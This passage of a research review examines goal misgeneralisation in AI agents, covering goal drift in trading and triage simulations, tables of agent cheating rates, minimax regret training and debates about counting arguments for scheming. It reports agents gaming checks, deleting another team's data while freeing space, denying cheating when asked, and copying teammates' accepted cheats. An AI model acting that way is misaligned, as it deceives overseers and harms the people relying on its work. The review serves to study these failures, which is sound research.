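In a second environment, agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. They were instructed to prioritise insured patients, but messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to prioritise the sickest. Taking over from GPT-4o-mini did much less harm here. After the version with a sub-goal, only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash did not fully recover. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than trading, but the difference could also reflect the models' preferences. An agent that "drifts" towards treating the sickest patients first may be acting on a value its developers deliberately trained into it.

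These studies show that the history of a task can compete with its stated goal, and that an agent can describe the goal correctly while failing to pursue it. The game-playing agents could not show this gap between description and behaviour. However, every model in the two studies dates from 2025 or earlier, and the agents always chose between just two opposed goals. Arike and colleagues thought their simulation was too simple to compare future models.

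### When a search becomes its own purpose

Agents set themselves sub-goals all the time, so a temporary goal need not come from outside. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, define goal drift more narrowly than Arike and colleagues do, as a temporary sub-goal dominating the overall goal of the task. This definition is the closest match to the problem of the spare keys in the literature on language-model agents.

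In one example, an agent has to combine several facts to answer a question. Its first search identifies the actress it needs, but it runs three more searches about the same film before moving on. In another example, some agents in a team search for answers and one verifies them. Rejecting bad answers is useful to the team, just as collecting keys is useful for opening chests. But the verifier keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough, and the extra rounds of revision can turn a success into a failure.

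Shen and colleagues trained a "steering agent" that monitors work in progress and intervenes when it seems to be going off course. Across seven sets of questions, it raised a single agent's performance by 6.66 points, with an average of 0.93 interventions per task. An untrained version raised it by only 1.84 points. When the trained version intervened as often as possible, the gain was 17.11 points. For a team of five agents, the trained version raised performance by 5.34 points, while the untrained version lowered it.

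The gains suggest that agents lose a good deal of performance to mistakes that an observer could correct. They don't measure how often a sub-goal replaced the intended goal, because good advice can also help an agent that is merely confused. The redundant searches are also ambiguous. The agent may have kept searching because searching had become its goal, or because it didn't realise that it had the answer. Telling the agent that it already has what it needs could distinguish the two. If it then moves on, it had failed to recognise that it had the answer and was not pursuing the wrong goal.

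In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) argues that drift covers at least two failures, one in which the agent loses its plan and another in which it keeps the plan but attaches it to the wrong object. Arjmandi built an agent for puzzle games in which ordinary code stored and enforced the plan. Removing this store raised the agent's abandonment score from 0 to 1, while errors about objects stayed at 0. The distinction is useful, but the experiment adds little support for it. The agent without the store never saw the plan that the score compared it with, so a high score is unsurprising. The main comparison used one game and three runs per condition, and no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs. Losing a plan also differs from pursuing one part of it too far.

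### Proxies learned from a correct reward

To get good evidence that a language model has learned a proxy in training, experimenters would have to know the reward and be sure it was correct. The model would also have to remain competent in a new situation while pursuing a goal other than the rewarded one, and do so in a fresh conversation, so that nothing in the context could explain the behaviour.

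The 2025 and 2026 studies of drift and cheating contain no experiment that meets all of these conditions. Arike, Menon and their colleagues didn't train the models they tested. Arike and colleagues list this as a limitation, because they studied only goals given in a prompt, not goals acquired in training. Shen and colleagues trained only the supervisor model and left the weights of the agents it supervised unchanged. Tests for cheating use finished models whose training rewards are largely unknown. These studies are the best-known measurements of agents losing track of their goals, not a full list of fine-tuning experiments, but they provide little direct support for the central claim about language models.

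In an older example, Shah and colleagues, who built the game with the apples and shields, gave the language model Gopher a few worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, two variables were unknown, and the model had to ask the user for their values before answering. Gopher coped well with one or three unknown variables, but when there were none, it still asked a needless question first, such as what the value of a plain number was. Asking questions had been a sub-goal of answering correctly, and the model kept doing it when it was no longer useful. This is similar to the spare keys example, but the dialogues were in the prompt, so it is another effect of context rather than of a reward that shaped the weights.

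Experimenters could test this directly by training a coding model on tasks where a thorough hidden check decides the reward and the visible tests always agree with that check. They would then give it tasks in which the visible tests miss something that the instructions plainly ask for. A model that had learned the true objective would still do what the instructions ask, while one that had learned the proxy would stop when the visible tests passed. The experimenters would also need to run the same tasks on the model before this training, because it might already have learned to stop there from human programmers. A second group of models, trained with a few incomplete sets of visible tests, would show whether exceptions weaken the proxy, as they did when Koch and colleagues occasionally moved the coin.

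### When "the check passes" replaces "the work is done"

Researchers have measured cheating by agents far more often. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Detecting it usually depends on people or other models reading through what the agent did, and both make mistakes. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent has used one.

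The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives cheating rates for 20 models, where each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further rates and details of the method, including that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company repeated each variant five times.

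| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

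These estimates are imprecise. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be as low as 1.2% or as high as 7.8%, so its rank among similar models means little. But the gap between 1% and 60% is far too large for this imprecision to explain. Even two models from the same developer, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are nearly 55 percentage points apart. Cheating is therefore not an unavoidable result of training a language model to do tasks.

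An average cheating rate also doesn't show whether the cheating is spread across scenarios or concentrated in a few. A rate of 4% could come from an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. We would expect the second pattern from a proxy that agrees with the true objective in almost all situations but differs from it in one kind.

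Even a high rate of agents fooling the checks on their work would be weaker evidence for the argument about sub-goals than it looks, mainly because the training reward is unknown. If some of the checks used in training could be fooled, the developers accidentally rewarded fooling them, and the model learned to do it. A better check would fix that problem, which is called reward misspecification, whereas Langosco and colleagues argue that a model can learn the wrong goal even when the check is perfect.

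A passing check, like the dust in the cleaning robot's vacuum cleaner, is also an effect of doing the work rather than a sub-goal. Cheating to pass a check could therefore support the broader claim that agents learn proxies, but it would not show that they come to value the steps on the way to a goal.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent shouldn't cross. One of Faisal's examples resembles the pursuit of a sub-goal more closely than tampering does. An agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Free space is only a means to a cache that works for everyone, and the agent sacrificed the end to the means. But the request was only for free space, so the deletion doesn't show that training made the agent care about means.

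Wording may also explain some of the cheating in a much larger study. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. An agent could take this instruction to mean that passing the tests was the task.

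Vaid's other results are more like inherited drift. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. As in the trading simulation, other agents' actions changed what an agent pursued without changing its weights. A wrong objective that spreads through shared records wouldn't show up in a test of one agent working alone.

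Asking the agents what they were trying to do gives mixed results. In the trading simulation, models' stated goals closely matched their behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of the runs that combined a sub-goal with outside pressure. But Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Asking a model about its objective therefore can't replace testing it in a situation where the intended goal and the proxy would lead to different behaviour.

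Faulty rewards and bad generalisation can also combine. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The training rewarded cheating by mistake, but it did not reward the later misbehaviour, so the models must have learned something broader than the particular cheats that were rewarded. This is evidence that language models can generalise from their training to objectives that nobody intended. Direct evidence for the present argument would be a model that was trained with checks no model could fool and then cheated on checks it could fool.

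## Which training methods keep agents on the true objective?

A wrong objective can go unnoticed when few training situations expose it. The obvious remedy is to train on more situations that distinguish the proxy from the true objective. Designers can build these by hand if they suspect a particular proxy. If nobody has thought of the proxy, a program can search for situations where the agent falls far short of what it could have achieved.

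*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, analyses minimax regret training mathematically and tests it in three maze games. The method worked very well when the program could calculate the best possible score in each maze, but did worse than ordinary training when the program had to estimate that score in a task with several steps.

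### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "level" for one version of an environment, such as a maze with a particular layout and cheese position. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true objective. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true score. If the proxy is reaching the corner of the maze, a level with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and nearly every level with cheese elsewhere is distinguishing.

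The shift between training and use is then a change in the proportion of distinguishing levels, from α in training to a larger share β in use. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximise the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Real training never finds the exact maximum, so the theorem assumes that it stops at a policy within ε of the best average, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy meets this standard in training but pursues the proxy perfectly once deployed, where its true score is more than β × C below the best.

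Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and that training stops once the agent's average score is within 2% of the best score. A pure proxy-seeker does as well as possible in the other 99% of levels. Even if it scores 0 in the distinguishing levels, its average is at most 0.01 below the best, so it meets the stopping criterion. If 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing and it loses more than 0.8 on each, it loses more than 0.72 on average.

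The theorem shows that such a policy could pass training. Whether training will produce one depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't cover. Keeping the share of distinguishing levels above ε doesn't guarantee success either, because an agent could pursue the proxy in only some of those levels and still pass.

### Searching for regret

An agent's regret in a level is the best score that any policy could get there, minus the agent's own score. The corner-seeker has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when the cheese is elsewhere. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary, which is a program that chooses the training levels, tries to make regret as large as possible while training adjusts the agent to make it as small as possible:

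min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here π is the agent's policy, Λ is the mixture of levels, and G is the agent's average regret on that mixture.

The adversary selects more of the levels where the agent neglects the true objective, because the agent's regret is high there, so it doesn't need a description of the proxy. In the example with 1% distinguishing levels, the shortfall under ordinary training is at most 0.01. An adversary that selected only the distinguishing levels would raise it to more than 0.8, too high for the agent to pass a 2% tolerance.

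By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best true score in use. This is because, if the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels the adversary could choose, including the one met in use. If the adversary finds a mixture that is only close to the worst, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret it misses.

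The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose cheese is behind one of two doors, the agent can't tell which, and it can open only one. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. Once the agent's regret in all other levels is below 0.5, further improvement there doesn't count towards this training objective, even if the agent still pursues a proxy in some of them.

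High regret is a better target for the adversary than low scores, because the lowest scores come from levels that no agent can solve, such as mazes in which walls surround the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary look for low scores in one of their games, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable under most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of those the ordinary generator produced when it put the cheese in the corner. The agents failed even in ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible score in an unsolvable maze is zero, so every agent's regret there is also zero.

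### Results in three mazes

All three games take place on a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The agent earns a reward for reaching the cheese. In non-distinguishing levels the cheese is always in the top left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese normally sits on a dish, but in distinguishing levels the two are apart. Touching either one ends the episode, and only the cheese earns a reward.
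- **Keys and chests.** Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The labels are approximate here, because collecting extra keys costs little if they lie on the way to a chest.

The study varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100%. It compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversary. The simpler one draws levels from the ordinary training mixture, stores up to 4,096 of those with the highest regret, and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The stronger one also edits the stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the agent's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could copy and vary a distinguishing level but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

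To keep agents on the true objective, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish that objective from the proxy in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Below these shares, agents competently pursued the proxy. The stronger adversary, when given exact regret, kept agents largely on the true objective in all three games at every positive share tested.

With the settings used in the two cheese games, a run draws roughly 1.6 million new levels, so at the lowest share, 0.001%, only about 16 of them would have been distinguishing. So few levels would have had little effect on ordinary training, but the adversary could store them and fill its collection with variations. The extra search roughly doubled the training time on the same hardware.

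When training contained no distinguishing levels, this adversary had nothing to copy and the agents misgeneralised. A version that could put the cheese anywhere, or change the numbers of keys and chests, still found distinguishing levels. The result at 0% therefore depends on whether the possible edits include one that produces a distinguishing level. Such edits remove the ambiguity on which Friedl and colleagues' lemma depends.

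Longer training was a poor substitute for an adversary. In the dish game, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps when 0.1% of levels distinguished it from the true objective. With a smaller share of these levels, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversaries had done after 200 million.

The share of exceptions an agent needs depends on how conspicuous the proxy is, so none of these thresholds is a general rule. In the earlier coin experiments, a share of 2% had already greatly weakened the proxy. In the dish game, the researchers made the proxy easy to learn by showing the agent the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When they showed each position once, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small shares.

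The trained agents weren't perfectly robust either. Some failed to reach the cheese in certain places in the maze, although they could reach it elsewhere.

### Why regret is hard to estimate in a multi-step task

Regret depends on the best possible score, which designers rarely know. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured regret exactly in the key game by having a program try every useful order of collection. With ten keys and three chests, there are 720 ways to pick three keys in order, 6 orders for the chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that a key always comes before the chest it opens. That makes 21,600 sequences, which a computer can check quickly. With ten keys and ten chests, the same formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ sequences.

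A more practical measure subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from the highest score it has ever achieved there. This works fairly well when the agent can get the reward through a single lucky find. For example, if a corner-seeking agent has a one-in-five chance of bumping into the cheese on each attempt, it has about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Once it does, its highest score shows that the cheese is reachable.

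If a high score takes three such accidents in the same attempt, the chance is 1 in 125, so ten attempts have only about an 8% chance of revealing that the score is possible. These odds are invented, but the key game has this structure. Its distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent busy collecting keys is unlikely to open several of them quickly by chance.

An estimate based on past success can then steer the adversary towards the wrong levels, as in this invented comparison:

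| | Many chests | Many keys |
|---|---|---|
| Most chests anyone could open | 3 | 3 |
| Most the agent has ever opened | 3 | 1 |
| Agent's current average | 2 | 1 |
| True regret | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated regret | 1 | 0 |

The agent has most to learn from the level with many keys, but estimated regret does not lead the adversary to select it. In the key game, the stronger adversary using this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Its ability to edit levels seems to have worsened the result, because it produced more of the levels that the estimate had wrongly ranked highly.

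This failure matters for the argument about sub-goals because longer tasks have more sub-goals that an agent might pursue for their own sake, and they also make it harder for a program to determine what the agent could have achieved.

### Better estimates since 2025

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route to the goal. Random generation rarely produces levels that require a key, and these are probably the hardest to learn. A regret estimate based on the best score so far misses them because it requires at least one successful attempt.

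Their alternative can detect regret even if the agent has never completed the level. It uses moments when the agent's expected return was higher than the return it went on to get. Suppose the agent's value function gives 0.3 at the start of a level and 0.7 once the agent picks up the key, but the agent then wanders off and never reaches the door. If the values are accurate and the environment has no randomness, a policy could reliably reach the key and expect a return of 0.7 from there, so the level's regret is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

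Adversaries that used this estimate produced more capable agents than those that used earlier estimates. Mead and colleagues aimed for competence, though, and their method may be less suited to catching a wrong objective because it relies on the agent's own value function, which can contain the same mistake. In the coin game, the critic assigned high value to the end wall with or without the coin, so missing the coin would not have shown up as a drop in value.

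The method also gives a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible ones. That could exclude a maze in which the agent always ignores the cheese. *Learnability* has the same problem. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to select levels because exact regret is intractable in complex environments. If an agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is a half and zero when p is zero. A level where a proxy-seeker often hits the coin by accident would score highly, but one where it never does would score zero.

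### What the method takes for granted

Minimax regret training assumes that designers can generate, and train agents in, situations that distinguish the true objective from the proxy. In a maze, this means moving the cheese. For a robot or a software agent, it requires a simulator that covers whatever will differ between training and use. Language models may help build one. *COvolve* (2026) describes a system in which language models generate both environments and the policies that act in them, as opponents in a zero-sum game. Such a system can still omit a distinguishing situation that nobody anticipated.

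The reward also has to be right in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare corner cases, and an adversary could make such an error more harmful. Suppose a bug in one level out of a million lets an agent collect a huge score. An agent that behaved as intended would have very high regret there, because the best possible score includes the exploit. The adversary would select that level repeatedly until the agent learned to use the bug, which it might never have encountered in ordinary training.

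Other methods avoid some of these requirements but add their own.

| Method | Main requirement | Are distinguishing situations needed in training? |
|---|---|---|
| State the goal in words | Instructions that the agent can't guess from the scene | Yes |
| Feedback from a language model | A model that can recognise the proxy and judge behaviour | Yes, at least a few |
| Ask an expert | Someone who knows the right action, available during use | No |
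| Separate ends from means in the reward | Many human choices between clips | It corrects the reward, not the agent's generalisation |

### Telling the agent its goal

An instruction such as "get the cheese" might keep an agent from settling on the corner. Giulio Starace's 2023 master's thesis explored whether task descriptions in ordinary language could bias agents towards the intended goal. Recent work on robots shows why a description may not be enough. Much of it concerns vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. These models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so this is evidence about a similar problem, not about learning from reward.

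*LangForce* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained such a model without instructions. Across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. The instructions added little because the scene usually showed which task to do.

*APT* (2026) explains this result with a bound that closely resembles the first theorem about ordinary training. Here ε is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the model has seen the scene. The best policy that ignores language has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it. If each scene has one usual instruction, given 99% of the time, and one alternative, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, so ignoring the words barely raises the loss. If the two instructions are equally common, the uncertainty rises to 1 bit, and ignoring the words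 can raise the loss much more.

An instruction therefore helps only if training includes scenes in which the agent needs it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes one way to create that need. Removing visual cues that reveal the task from the training images encourages the model to follow the instruction.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes models that do respond to the instruction, but with a familiar movement regardless of where the objects are. While the robot is choosing a movement, the paper's remedy strengthens the influence that the instruction has through the image and suppresses the instruction's direct influence on the movement. Researchers can expose both this failure and the failure to pay attention to the words by moving objects or changing the instruction, which again means constructing a distinguishing situation.

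### Letting a language model judge

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 to try to correct a partly trained agent. The agent had learned to find cheese placed randomly in a small region at the top right of a maze. Two-thirds of the way through training, the researchers gave GPT-4 samples of the agent's behaviour and asked how it might fail elsewhere. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 responded that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable, and it suggested moving the cheese.

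The simplest response would have been to continue training with the cheese moved, but the researchers assumed that designers might be unable to do this, perhaps because they had no reward for the new mazes. They ran the agent in such mazes only to collect 158 examples of its behaviour. GPT-4 then chose the better example in each of 1,800 pairs. Its choices depended slightly on which example came first, so the researchers asked about every pair twice, with the order reversed. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it as the reward for the last third of training, in the original mazes.

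In the test, the agent did better than one trained on the ordinary reward for seven of the ten region sizes, and about equally well for the other three. It did no better when the region was a single square, as expected from the argument from unidentifiability. Even if a reward model gives reward for reaching the cheese and not the corner, an agent pursuing either objective gets the same reward when the cheese is always in the corner.

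GPT-4's diagnosis was useful, but the correction worked only where training still contained some variation. Correcting the reward earlier might also be more effective. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that early goals persisted through a second stage of training, which suggests that a late change of reward may leave some of the proxy goal in place.

### Asking an expert

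An agent that can recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help doesn't have to resolve every ambiguity in training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the coin game. One agent trained with the coin always at the far right, and a second, the expert, trained with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and could hand control to the expert for one step at a time.

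In one set of trials, the agent asked an expert for help whenever it was unusually unsure which action to take. This improved its score, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It seldom asked when it came across a coin in the middle of the level, the only change from training. The researchers then applied an anomaly detector, a program that flags observations unlike those in training, to the agent's internal representation of the screen. This worked better than relying on the agent's own uncertainty, but only about as well as asking at random moments. Random requests worked because many came early, while the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

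To find out what a good strategy would look like, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels, which designers can't normally do. The controller given the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. The agent's representation apparently didn't encode the coin at all.

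Any method that relies on the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations has a serious problem, because an agent that has learned a proxy may have learned to ignore the feature that makes a new situation different. Such an agent would treat a level with a misplaced coin as an ordinary one. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for learning when to hand over control to an expert. Agents have no access to the expert during training.

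Agents that plan can also check their own targets. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) trained an evaluator that rejects targets the agent can't reach, which improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent. An evaluator like this might have stopped the agent in the maze game from chasing the key icons in its inventory display, but it wouldn't have prevented the agent from collecting spare keys, since those were within reach.

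### Separating ends from means in the reward

All the training methods above need a source for the correct reward or the right action. A reward learned from people's choices between clips can credit the means as well as the end. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* offers a way to avoid this. Marklund and Van Roy model a person's score for a clip as

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T)

where each r is the reward for one step, s_T is the state in which the clip ends, and V is how much the person expects from there on. The method learns r and V together, then trains the agent on r alone. A chess player who prefers clips in which the opponent loses the queen would affect V. The reward would still be for winning.

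The two quantities can be separated because rewards add up along the clip, while V counts only at the end. For example, two clips of equal length might both end at the top of a ladder, with the agent waiting there throughout one of them. V(s_T) is the same for both, so it cancels in the comparison. If the person cares only about what lies beyond the ladder, neither clip contains any reward and the person has no preference, so the method learns no reward for standing at the top.

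Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method works even for people with mistaken beliefs. The proof assumes that people rank clips by the futures they imagine following them, and that some reward function can express their preferences. In a test, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through an outer wall and come out on the opposite side, so they valued the other corners highly. The method recovered the same reward from both people.

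The method needed about 15,000 choices between clips, or 600 for each square of the grid, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future were large compared with the rewards, as they would be in a long task with a distant goal. Comparing only clips that end in the same state sped up learning.

A correct reward doesn't by itself prevent objective misgeneralisation, but minimax regret training needs a reward that stays correct even in rare situations. A learned reward that gives credit for the means to a goal, rather than the goal itself, would fail in those situations. If the agent were rewarded for holding keys, an adversary would find the mazes with the most spare keys and train the agent to collect them all.

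## Does the argument hold for more capable agents in real-world tasks?

The evidence for objective misgeneralisation comes mostly from small agents in small games. Agents that do real jobs train on far more varied situations and have much larger networks, and many can reason about what they are doing. Any of these differences might stop an agent from settling on a proxy, so Langosco and colleagues' conclusion doesn't necessarily extend from mazes to office work.

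### Complexity also exposes proxies

A complex environment contains many proxies, but also many situations in which they fail. Suppose a coding agent has learned to aim at passing the visible tests. Over thousands of varied tasks, some will have incomplete tests. If the agent's reward depends on whether the code works, it loses reward on those tasks, and training pushes it away from the proxy. The coin game supports this objection, since moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly weakened the agent's habit of running right.

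But the variety has to be the right kind. The games that Langosco and colleagues adapted came from a suite whose designers wanted agents to generalise well, so every level had a new layout. The agents learned to cope with new layouts, but they learned nothing about the coin because it never moved. In another experiment, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze and varied the size of the region. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

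Variety may also fail to help if an agent can tell which kind of task it is facing. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put a label, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice question and trained the model on a mixture of answers from two characters. "Alice" answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The finished model answered as each character about half the time.

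Next, the researchers rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. In a version with six labels, training on any three led the model to refuse under the other three. When the labels were years, the model still underperformed on tasks from 2027 after training on tasks from 2025 and then 2026.

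Barzdukas and colleagues designed the model to fail in this way and don't expect natural failures to look much like it. Their result shows that adding training tasks needn't remove a wrong rule, but it isn't evidence that such rules are common. The objection is good for ordinary proxies, provided training includes situations where the proxy loses reward. If training includes no such situations, the lemma of Friedl and colleagues applies, however varied the rest of the training is.

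### Larger models can represent more of everything

A larger model can represent more complicated objectives, but it can also represent subtler proxies, such as "a payment page that will satisfy this reviewer". The problem may therefore persist as models grow, even if smaller agents learned proxies only because the true objective was too complicated for them. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a model that speeds up a piece of code. Without deceiving anyone, a capable model may write a sophisticated program that passes every test it has been given but still has a bug on some untested input.

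An agent can understand an objective without adopting it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out that training, rather than the model itself, selects the model's goals, favouring low error and whatever else the inductive biases favour. They illustrate the danger with an agent that has one component to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. A better predictor makes the agent less clumsy, but if the scorer is biased towards the wrong results, it also makes the agent more effective at bringing them about.

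InstructGPT, an early language model, provides evidence on both sides. OpenAI trained it to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues take this to suggest that it had learned a fairly general form of obedience, which is close to what its designers wanted. But it also competently answered questions that its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues conjectured that this was objective misgeneralisation. If both readings are right, the model learned something broader than its training examples, and its developers wanted only some of the resulting behaviour.

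### Can an agent reason its way out?

A language-model agent can count the keys and chests and conclude that it has enough keys, whereas the agent in the maze had no obvious way to check whether another key would be useful. This is a serious objection to the argument, because fresh reasoning should catch a sub-goal that persists only through habit.

However, the reasoning has to start from some goal. An agent that wants open chests will work out that it should leave the spare keys alone, but one that has come to want keys will use the same ability to find more of them. In the discussion of *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, a forum version of the argument, Ngo explains that good goals must generalise well enough to block the harmful strategies an agent arrives at by reasoning. He expects this to become harder as the reasoning improves.

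Suppose an agent has learned two goals, to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and its notion of honesty differs slightly from ours. Ngo and colleagues expect a capable agent to find strategies that are honest by its own standard but dishonest by ours. Searching more widely makes this more likely. If, for illustration, one money-making strategy in a thousand is of this kind, an agent that considers ten strategies has about a 1% chance of finding one, while an agent that considers 5,000 has a chance above 99%. If these strategies also tend to make more money, the second agent will often choose one.

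Reasoning helps most when the agent can consult a written statement of the correct goal, as a language model usually can. An agent distracted by a side task may need only a reminder of that goal. It still has to act on its reasoning, though, and in the trading simulation some agents identified the correct goal but kept the wrong stocks.

### Does it matter how many wrong goals there are?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that even if wrong objectives vastly outnumber right ones, it does not follow that training is likely to find a wrong one. They are criticising an argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue others later. Proponents of that argument say we should expect training to produce schemers because many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while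 only a few specific goals would make it behave well sincerely.

Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to arithmetic. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gives wrong answers on most of the other pairs. Such networks do generalise to new sums, although someone counting functions would expect them to fail.

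Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and co-workers deliberately produced image classifiers that fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. These networks were close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. Ordinary training clearly doesn't pick at random from the networks that fit the training data.

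The underlying mistake, according to Belrose and Pope, is to give every possibility the same probability. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is:

- 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random
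- 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it
- 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle

The proportion of wrong goals depends on how one lists the goals, just as "a random chord" has no single meaning until someone specifies how to draw it. One also can't tell from the list alone how training selects from it.

Evan Hubinger and others reply that one should count the possible settings of a network's weights rather than the functions, which gives simple functions a larger share. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes describes counting and simplicity as two aspects of the same idea.

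Whether the argument holds depends on how complex the wrong goals are, as well as how many there are. Suppose the true objective takes 10 bits to specify, each extra bit halves the share of networks that implement a goal, and 30 wrong goals also fit the training data. If each wrong goal takes 12 bits, together they are 30/2², or 7.5, times as common as the true objective. If each takes 16 bits, they are 30/2⁶, or about 0.47, times as common. Nobody knows how to measure the complexity of these goals for a large model.

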